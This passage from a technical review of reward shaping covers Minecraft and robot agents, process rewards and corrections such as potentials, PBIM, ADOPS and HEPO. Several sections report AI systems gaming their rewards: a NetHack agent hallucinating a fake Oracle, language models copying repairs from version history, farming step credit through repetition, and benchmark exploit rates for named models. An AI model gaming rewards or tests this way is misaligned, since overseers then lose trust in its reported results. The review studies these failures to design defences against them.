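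One of their tasks gave a success reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier agents had made no meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With the Motif reward added, the agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time (the retelling by Dharna and colleagues gives 40 percent), but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like random other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The simulator checked only what was on the screen, so it gave the full reward.

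An agent trained on the success reward alone never found this trick. The language model's reward didn't favour hallucinating, but it taught the agent to survive long enough to do so. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward produced acceptable behaviour on its own. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. When they changed the check so that hallucinations didn't count, the agent trained with the original wording could still do the task, but less often.

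All the stalling thresholds in earlier sections assume that the agent gets the success reward only for success. This assumption still can't be relied on in current training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes language models that were supposed to repair software but copied the finished repair from the project's version history or from spare copies of the code. The researchers had to delete those copies and protect the test files.

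### Rewards for every step

Process rewards, which score each step of a language model's written solution as well as the final answer, are the recent method most similar to distance terms. They make learning easier for the same reason that a reward for approaching a cow does, and models exploit them much as the agent that kept placing one plank exploited its reward.

In *ScalePRM* (2025), some models received part of their reward based on the share of steps that were correct. They split simple operations into many tiny steps, nearly all of them correct. When another version divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step and received the full score. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports solutions that collapsed into one very long step.

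Repetition is even more common. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two existing kinds of process reward climbed quickly while the models repeated themselves and became less accurate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly wrote the same criticism, which raised its process reward and lowered its outcome reward. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that reliably earn it. None of these papers reports how often this happens across training runs, and the researchers mention the failures mainly to explain their fixes.

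*Dejavu* (2025) rewards a robot when its view resembles one from a successful past attempt. The robot could collect this reward without making progress by finding a similar-looking pose and vibrating in place, so the researchers added terms to discourage idling. Without those terms, the robot succeeded about as often but needed noticeably longer episodes.

The other comes from a proof about spacecraft docking in *SCoCaT* (2026). Hovering just outside the port earns 99 percent as much per step as being docked, so docking should win. But the researchers' training method enforces safety limits by discounting the future whenever the spacecraft breaks one. At the port, a limit on docking speed can remove 30 percent of all later reward at every step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value of being docked falls to

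$$\frac{0.7 \times (1-0.99)}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.7} \approx 2.3 \text{ percent}$$

of what it was, and hovering is far better. This is the stalling problem again, although here a safety rule caused it and the shaping weights looked sensible.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt to answer this. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations, covering traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's network, and in some cases the length of training, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations.

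Training on the proxy reduced the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks got larger. In the traffic simulation, for instance, small networks let the self-driving car merge by slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks earned more proxy reward by stopping the car so that it never merged. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen the proxy and true rewards rise together.

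In most of the simulations Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. Correlation was still some guide to exploitation, since the pairs with the highest correlation showed none and those with a negative correlation showed the most.

Making agents more capable sometimes raised the true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. But a few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive indefinitely.

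Whether an agent is exploiting a reward depends partly on which reward the researchers call the true one. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues took the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues, who adapted the same simulation, took health as the true reward and made cost dominate the proxy. An agent that spends more on insulin to keep a patient healthy would be exploiting the proxy in Pan and colleagues' version, but serving the true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' version.

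Later studies mostly test language models that write code, where exploitation usually means passing the tests without solving the problem. They don't find a simple upward trend:

- In *SpecBench* (2026), almost all models did well on the tests they could see. Stronger models lost less on hidden tests, but even the strongest lost something.
- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had both the highest success rate of the models quoted here, 88.5 percent, and no exploits at all. GPT-4o succeeded 79.5 percent of the time and exploited the task in 0.9 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 percent.
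- *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less as they improved, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 exploited ambiguous problems at a higher rate. Its researchers couldn't rule out that exploitation had simply moved to harder tasks.
- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend at the bottom of the scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its reward only 8 percent of the time, and substantial exploitation appeared only in larger models.

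These results are consistent with each other if ability has two effects. A more capable agent is better at finding exploits, but has less need for them when it can do the task honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) supports this. Judges classed 57.1 percent of solutions to its machine-learning tasks as reward hacking, and the rate fell when larger datasets made the honest solution easier. Telling models to produce valid solutions reduced the rate by only 6 percentage points. Companies also train newer models not to cheat, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of ability on exploitation.

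Agents have to explore to find an exploit. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several rounds before finding a way to cheat, and once they had, they almost always cheated again.

For Minecraft's shaping terms, this suggests that the middle of training is the risky period. An untrained agent can't collect the shaping rewards, and an expert gains more by finishing the task. The stalling condition implies the same, because its threshold is lower for a beginner than for an expert. However, an expert still gains more by stalling if an unbounded term yields enough reward to exceed the expert's threshold.

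### Other failures that look like exploitation

An agent can fail to get milk for three reasons. If it exploits the reward, its return is higher than the intended behaviour would bring. If it fails to explore, its return is low because it never found the rewarded behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent does well in training under a correct reward but learns the wrong goal. For example, if every cow in training stood beside a pond, the agent might learn to walk to ponds, and nobody would notice until it met a cow in a dry field. The return during training distinguishes the first two problems, but the third shows only when conditions differ from training.

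By this test, many reported loops may not be exploitation. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) reports that PPO agents in Pokémon Red often degenerate into repeating actions, opening menus or wandering. The paper's summary of the problem doesn't suggest that these loops earned reward. If they didn't, the agents had just failed to learn anything better.

A small research team retrained OpenAI's VPT agent in Minecraft with new rewards. One version earned 2 points for each new patch of ground and 100 for each new type of landscape, but lost points for injuries and lost 300 for dying. This agent learned to explore, avoid falls and drowning, and behave more carefully at night.

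Another version earned points only for collecting items, with 1 point for common ones such as dirt, 5 for coal or iron ore, and 25 for rarer materials. The team hoped it would learn to survive so it could collect more. It gathered common and rare items well, but it never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying of hunger or at night.

By dying at night, the agent fell short on its own reward as well as on what the team wanted, since it could have gathered more items if it had survived. Its behavior was therefore not exploitation. Failure to explore is a good explanation, because the starting agent had no habit of building shelters and placing blocks at random will hardly ever produce one. A short planning horizon may also have contributed. A night in Minecraft lasts about 10,000 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.999, an item collected the next morning is worth less than 0.01%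 as much as one collected at dusk.

The third experiment tried and failed to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five phases, each with rewards for different materials. Under every setting the team tried, the agent either kept its old habits or began to wander at random. The team attributed this to a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues its own goal, which here would be to keep imitating human play.

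Simpler explanations fit at least as well. The team penalized the agent for moving away from its previous policy, to stop it forgetting its skills. If the penalty was too strong, it would preserve the old habits, and if it was too weak, the skills would decay into wandering. The team saw both results. They also mention training each phase for 10,000 game updates in ten copies of the game, which is less than an hour and a half of play if that was the full amount. Baker and colleagues had already retrained VPT models with item rewards and far more practice, and those agents went on to craft diamond tools. Their earlier imitation training did not prevent this. It also did not stop the team's own exploring agent from learning, since that agent's reward was easy to find: new ground is always a few steps away.

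The sword reward also gave the agent an incentive to die early, which the team seems to have overlooked. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 for dying. Without discounting, it lost as many points in 500 steps (25 seconds) with no reward as it did by dying, so an agent that expected to find nothing for longer than that did better to die at once. With discounting, dying at once is still better if $\gamma$ is above 0.998 and the agent expects no reward at all. The team describes no agent that learned to kill itself, which is a further sign that the agent was learning very little from the reward, whether good or bad.

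Failure to explore, short training and a strong pull towards old behaviour can together explain both failures without an inner goal, though they don't rule one out. To support the inner-goal explanation, the team would have to show that the agent had often collected the new rewards in training and still went back to its old behaviour.

### The short record for Minecraft's own terms

The papers on MineDojo and Plan4MC describe no agent that exploited their distance, depth or attack terms. The design of some of those terms probably explains this. A best-so-far distance term can't reward an agent twice for covering the same ground, and MineDojo's reward for killing a cow is large enough to make extra hits a waste of time. Plan4MC's digging policy trains for only 50 steps at a time, which leaves little time to collect reward by repeating the same actions.

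This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers do find exploits in Minecraft when they look for them. Li and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues all found agents exploiting other kinds of reward, as the previous section described.

Both papers report success rates, as is usual, which would hide such exploitation of the hand-written terms. An agent that loiters beside a tree counts as a failure, just like one lost in a field. Yuan and colleagues kept the most successful version of most skills, which would hide it too. Plan4MC's mining term is the most likely place for an unreported case, since it gives 2 points per step for standing near a block.

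Researchers could easily settle the question by publishing how much shaping reward the failed episodes earned. If an agent fails to cut a log in 500 steps but earns close to 1,000 points before weighting and discounting, it has spent nearly the whole episode beside the tree.

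## Corrections that remove the incentive, and what they cost

MineCLIP scores how well an agent's view matches the task. Agents rewarded with this score could end up staring at a motionless target, such as a portal, without approaching it. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in the score since the previous step, so an agent earned nothing for staring at an unchanging view.

The same fix seemed to work very badly on the farm animals, but Fan and colleagues also tested a third version, which makes the comparison less clear. The figures are success rates in percent.

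| Task | Score above chance | Raw score | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The raw score, also a level-form reward, did as badly as the difference form. The level-form version that succeeded subtracted the score of a random guess and ignored anything below it, because Fan and colleagues considered such low scores too uncertain. The difference form used the raw score, so the experiment changed both the form of the reward and the score it was based on. A fair test would have used the change in the adjusted score. For portals, agents trained on the difference form succeeded in 37.4 percent of episodes, but Fan and colleagues give no figure for the level form.

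### Why a neutral term can teach less

Rewarding the change in score (the difference form) is more sensitive to noise than rewarding the score itself (the level form). If the score rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 while an agent walks up to a cow over 50 steps, the difference form gives only 0.01 per step, and a random error of 0.05 is five times that. The level form gives 0.5 more per step beside the cow than at the start, so the same error hardly matters.

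The other handicap remains even when the measurements are perfect. PPO judges an action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turns out than expected. Exact potential-based shaping lowers the expected return of every action in a state by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) notes that the shaping therefore leaves PPO's ideal updates unchanged. It can help only when the agent's estimates of expected return are inaccurate, as they are early in training. A level-form reward changes the advantages, so it can push the agent much harder, either toward the intended behavior or away from it.

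### Turning a direct reward into a potential

Jeon and colleagues measured how this affects a simulated humanoid robot. They trained it to run at commanded speeds, using PPO and 4,096 copies in parallel. Three shaping terms encouraged it to stay upright, keep its body 0.6 metres above the ground and hold its legs symmetrically. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, another used them as potentials, and a third left them out. Each version had ten training runs.

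The potentials only slightly improved learning speed and final performance on the task's own reward. The main benefits were consistency and easier tuning. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 with no shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, changes to the direct rewards often spoiled the running, while changes to the potentials made much less difference.

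The robot's height shows why. With the direct reward, its body stayed at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target. With the potential, it ran at 0.639 metres and earned more of the task's reward overall. The designers' guess about the best height was slightly off, and only the potential let the robot depart from it. The potentials were still useful, because without any shaping the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns.

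Jeon and colleagues had to give up part of the guarantee to get these results. Training became unstable when the shaping term included the discount factor, so they set the factor to 1 in that term and kept it at 0.99 for the return. This adds 1 percent of the potential as a direct reward at every step, so the robot still had a small incentive to match the designers' posture.

### Shifting the potential

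A potential can rank every state correctly and still discourage good moves early in training. In Q-learning, the first update raises a table entry only if the reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the entry's starting value. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and a starting value of 1, that threshold is 0.05. If a step towards the goal earns only 0.02, its entry falls, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

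Müller and Kudenko correct this by shifting the whole potential by a constant:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}, \qquad b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r.$$

Here $r$ is the task's reward for an ordinary step. The shift adds $b$ to the reward at every step except the last, so that steps towards the goal exceed the threshold and steps away from it don't. It leaves the order of the states unchanged, and the theorem still holds.

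On a 25-by-25 grid where only the goal gave a reward, the agent found the best route within 250,000 training steps only when the shift matched the starting values. The method also helped a neural network on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent loses 1 point per step in this test, and the predicted shift of about 1 gave the best policies.

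The drawback appears where an episode ends, because the potential there has to stay at zero. If the agent loses 1 point per step, the starting values are zero and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the shift lowers every other potential by 20. Ending an episode anywhere then earns 20 points more than before. On the grid with a penalty per step, some runs learned the best route very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where time had once run out. A designer also needs to know the starting values, which are hard to control in a neural network.

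### Fading the term out

A simpler correction is to let the agent use the extra reward early on and then remove it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* does this with policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns one set of values from the task's reward and another from the designer's advice. It chooses actions by adding the two, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily from 1 to 0. After that, the advice no longer affects its choices, so the agent can still learn the best policy even if the advice was bad.

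The method grew out of a failed attempt to repair the 2015 conversion of arbitrary rewards into potentials. The repair made the agent add back the latest potential whenever it chose an action. This restored the guarantee, but on a two-by-two grid the agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. The agent was still learning the potential, which grew more negative for the recommended actions, so adding it back penalised the actions that the advice favoured.

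PIES sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from bad advice on the tiny grid. But there, the researchers tuned the speed of fading separately for good and bad advice. The best speed removed bad advice after about 5 episodes and good advice after about 50, so a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed as well.

Fading also works only if the agent can do without the advice by the time it is gone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a curiosity reward to find them consistently. The researchers reduced the curiosity reward to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, then quickly got worse as the halfway point approached, and never recovered.

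### Paying now and charging later

Curiosity rewards are hard to write as potentials because they depend on everything the agent has seen. An agent rewarded for unpredictable sights may also keep watching a screen that shows random images. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a conversion that needs no explicit potential. The method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the curiosity reward as usual and subtracts all of it on the last step.

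The conversion works for any extra reward that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. Once converted, the extra reward has a discounted total of zero over the episode, whatever policy the agent follows. Forbes and colleagues point out that the delay is useful because it makes this hard for the agent to discover. The agent pursues the extra reward for a while before it learns that doing so adds nothing to its total. If it learns this before it has solved the task, the extra reward stops helping.

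PBIM was tested in a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An extra curiosity reward favoured places the agent had seldom visited in the episode. In the version below, PBIM also subtracts the average curiosity reward, so that the last step doesn't always bring a large penalty.

| Curiosity reward | Result | No curiosity | Plain curiosity | PBIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
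| Weak | Millions of steps to converge | 2.95 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Weak | Steps per episode afterwards | 35.9 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Strong | Millions of steps to converge | Never | 6.07 | 1.26 |
| Strong | Steps per episode afterwards | 635 | 62.0 | 51.2 |

The correction slightly slowed learning with the weak reward but produced a slightly better final policy. With the strong reward, which often changed the best behaviour, the correction made learning almost five times faster, and the version that didn't subtract the average failed completely. The two settings also differ in their discount factor.

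In long episodes, PBIM's final penalty becomes very large because it has to make up for all the discounting since the reward it cancels. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling 1 point from the first step takes a penalty of 2.7 points after 100 steps, 151 after 500 and almost 23,000 after 1,000. If a designer applied PBIM to Plan4MC's mining term, 2 points for standing beside a log on the first step would lead to a penalty of about 300 points on step 500. On Montezuma's Revenge, PBIM agents never scored a point, though the researchers ran each version only once.

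Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method as generalized reward matching (GRM), which can take each payment back sooner. In one version, the agent returns each payment after $D$ steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D} F_{t-D}.$$

GRM cancels any remaining reward on the last step. A long delay makes it equivalent to PBIM, while a delay of zero cancels the reward before the agent can learn from it. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers every form of potential-based shaping.

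On Montezuma's Revenge, GRM worked best with a delay of one step ($D = 1$), but still scored significantly lower than plain curiosity. At that delay, the agent's reward is roughly the change in the curiosity reward since the previous step. This is the same kind of term as the change in MineCLIP's score and has the same weakness. An agent that keeps finding equally surprising things receives almost no reward.

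### Correcting only the harmful payments

PBIM and GRM cancel every extra reward, including those that encourage good behaviour. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), introduced in 2025, changes an extra reward only when that reward would alter the agent's preferences. The agent separately estimates the task reward and the extra reward it can expect. ADOPS then compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour.

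Suppose the agent expects 10 points from the task and 5 from curiosity, for a total of 15. One action would bring 8 from the task and 9 from curiosity. Its total of 17 would attract the agent even though the action is worse for the task, so ADOPS deducts slightly more than 2 points to bring the total just below 15. Another action would bring 11 from the task but only 1 from curiosity. ADOPS adds 3 points to raise its total from 12 to 15, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

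This is more general than potential-based shaping because different policies can collect different totals from the extra reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* uses ADOPS to argue against the common belief that useful shaping must be potential-based. The guarantee requires reasonably accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it.

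On Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS did significantly better than PIES and GRM. Only the best version beat plain curiosity by a statistically significant margin. It phased the corrections in gradually because the estimates are poor early in training.

ADOPS can correct an exploit only after the agent has learned that another action earns more task reward, which is a weakness in the tasks that need shaping most. An agent that has never succeeded estimates zero task reward for every action. Its estimate for loitering beside a tree is then no lower than its estimate for hitting the tree, so ADOPS does not reduce the reward for loitering.

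### Requiring the agent to do no worse

Another approach leaves the extra reward alone and checks the result. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies side by side. One learns only from the designer's extra rewards. The other learns from both kinds of reward, but has to do at least as well on the task as the first:

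$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

Here $J$ is the return from the task's own reward, $H$ is the return from the extra rewards, and $\pi_H$ is the policy trained on the extra rewards alone. The method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization (HEPO), enforces the condition by multiplying the task reward by $1+\alpha$. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the main policy does worse than $\pi_H$ on the task and falls when it does better, so the designer doesn't have to find a fixed weight by trial and error. Each policy collects half of the episodes and learns from all of them, so the method needs no extra experience.

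Lee and colleagues found that HEPO did better than ordinary PPO on simulated robot tasks where experts had carefully tuned the extra rewards. They also asked non-experts to write reward functions. PPO often failed with these, but HEPO could match the performance achieved with the experts' rewards.

HEPO guarantees only that the trained policy does at least as well on the task as its reference policy, which may be very poor. If a reference policy trained on Plan4MC's mining term learned to stand beside a tree and never cut it down, its task return would be zero. The condition would then be $J(\pi) \ge 0$, which every policy satisfies, including one that also loiters. An earlier method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), uses a policy trained on the task reward alone as its reference. If that policy eventually becomes optimal, the shaped one has to be optimal too. But with a sparse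 reward, the reference may score zero for most of training, and during that time EIPO's condition is no stricter than $J(\pi) \ge 0$.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

All these methods need an extra reward to start from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, from June 2026, gets one from a model that can interpret images. The researchers show the model pairs of images from the agent's training and ask which is closer to a goal described in words. They train a small network on the answers and use its score as the potential, scaled to stay below 0.9 so that reaching the goal, which earns 1, is still worthwhile when the potential drops to zero.

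Because the potential keeps changing, the method recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored experience after each update.

The researchers tested seven tasks with simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Their models, which were small enough to run on one graphics card, were often wrong. They picked the better image between 48 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the task. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5 percent. One of the models, used on four tasks, picked whichever image came second at least 80 percent of the time.

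Even so, on the button task, where the answers were 59 percent accurate, the agent learned faster with the potential than with a reward that humans had written using the exact positions of objects. Where the answers were no better than chance, the potential gave a slight improvement over the task's reward alone. An earlier method that added such a score directly to the reward did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others.

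To test how many wrong answers the method could tolerate, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Learning was clearly faster once 60 percent of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, the agent at first learned more slowly than with no shaping, but it still learned to open the door. A direct reward based on those answers would have encouraged the agent to keep the door shut.

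Rewarding the level of MineCLIP's scores seemed to work far better than using them as a potential, but for the arms the potential was safer. Noise probably did less damage there than in Minecraft, because the arms had a fixed camera and a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, while in Minecraft the whole view changes whenever the agent turns its head.

### Does the guarantee matter in limited training?

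Lee and colleagues object to policy invariance as a goal. It guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent may never get close to that policy, and they report that methods with this guarantee often do worse than training directly on the extra rewards. The evidence above partly supports them. PBIM, GRM and PIES all did worse than plain curiosity on Montezuma's Revenge, and Müller and Kudenko's agents either learned quickly or never learned, depending on a constant that makes no difference in theory.

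However, exact potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so a researcher can safely pick the saved policy with the highest return, as Yuan and colleagues did for Plan4MC's mining skill. This guarantee does not cover how quickly training finds better policies.

Montezuma's Revenge is also a favourable test for uncorrected rewards. Exploring new rooms is most of what the game requires, so a curiosity reward rarely conflicts with the score. A correction therefore has little to fix, and the comparison mainly shows its drawbacks. In the grid world with the key and the door, PBIM's advantage grew as the curiosity reward conflicted more often with the best behaviour. On a small grid beside a cliff, agents with plain curiosity never reached the goal, while those with PBIM did as well as agents without curiosity.

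More training can make up for a weak neutral term, but not for an exploit. The uncorrected term is often the sensible choice when the training run is short and the term can add only a little reward. The case for an exact correction gets stronger as training lengthens and the total reward the term can add grows.

### Step rewards for language models

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems arrived at similar corrections. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used models to score each step of a solution and added these scores to the reward for a correct answer. This often failed to help, and sometimes produced worse results than the success reward alone. The language models had learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps.

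If a correct step earns 0.9, repeating it 20 times adds 18 points, far more than a success reward of 1. Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. The other sets each reward to the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so repeating a step with the same score earns nothing. With these changes, training improved all the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models they tested.

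*Stop Summation* (2025) introduces PURE, a method that values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its steps. Twenty good steps are worth no more than one, and a single mistake lowers the value of every step that led to it. Training with the usual sum collapsed almost at once. Models trained with the minimum reached about the same accuracy as models trained on checked answers, in 30 percent as many training steps. The best model was also trained on checked answers for a tenth of its problems.

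Taking the minimum of the step scores removes the reward for repetition but encourages the model to write fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score. Checking some final answers rewards the model for solving the problem, regardless of how it divides its work into steps.

### Rewriting Plan4MC's mining term

Plan4MC's mining term pays 2 points for every step spent within 1.5 blocks of the target, which makes loitering attractive. A potential can reward the same progress without this incentive. Suppose an agent starts 6 blocks from a log, moves one block per step and needs 60 consecutive hits to break it. Let the potential be the number of blocks it has gained on the log plus the number of hits it has landed in a row:

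$$\Phi = (6 - d) + n, \qquad f_t = \gamma\,\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the log and $n$ is the number of hits, which resets to zero if the agent stops hitting. The potential is zero at the start and whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. If the agent loses sight of the log, the program keeps the last known distance.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the individual rewards are:

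| Event | Old term | New term |
|---|---|---|
| First step towards the log | 1 | 0.99 |
| First hit | 2 | 0.94 |
| Standing beside the log without hitting | 2 | −0.05 |
| Stopping after 30 hits | 2 | −30.05 |
| Breaking the log, with a success reward of 100 | 100 | 36 |

The new term distinguishes hitting from standing still from the first hit, and charges the agent for abandoning a half-broken log. Over an episode of up to 500 steps that ends when the log breaks, the discounted totals, including the success reward, are:

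| Behaviour | Old term | New term |
|---|---|---|
| Walk up and break the log at once | 143.5 | 52.6 |
| Walk up and stand there until time runs out | 194.7 | 0 |
| Walk up, wait, and break the log on the last step | 195.4 | 0.7 |

With the new term, any positive success reward is enough in theory to make breaking the log at once the best choice, while the old term needed a success reward of about 200. In practice, the success reward should be more than 64, the potential just before the last hit. Otherwise, the step that completes the task will look like a loss.

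The new term requires the program to count consecutive hits on the same block correctly. It also gives an untrained agent less reason to stay near the tree. If the agent lands two or three hits and stops, it gains a few points and immediately loses them, whereas the old term would have kept giving it 2 points per step. Only a training run could show whether agents would still learn to cut wood as quickly.
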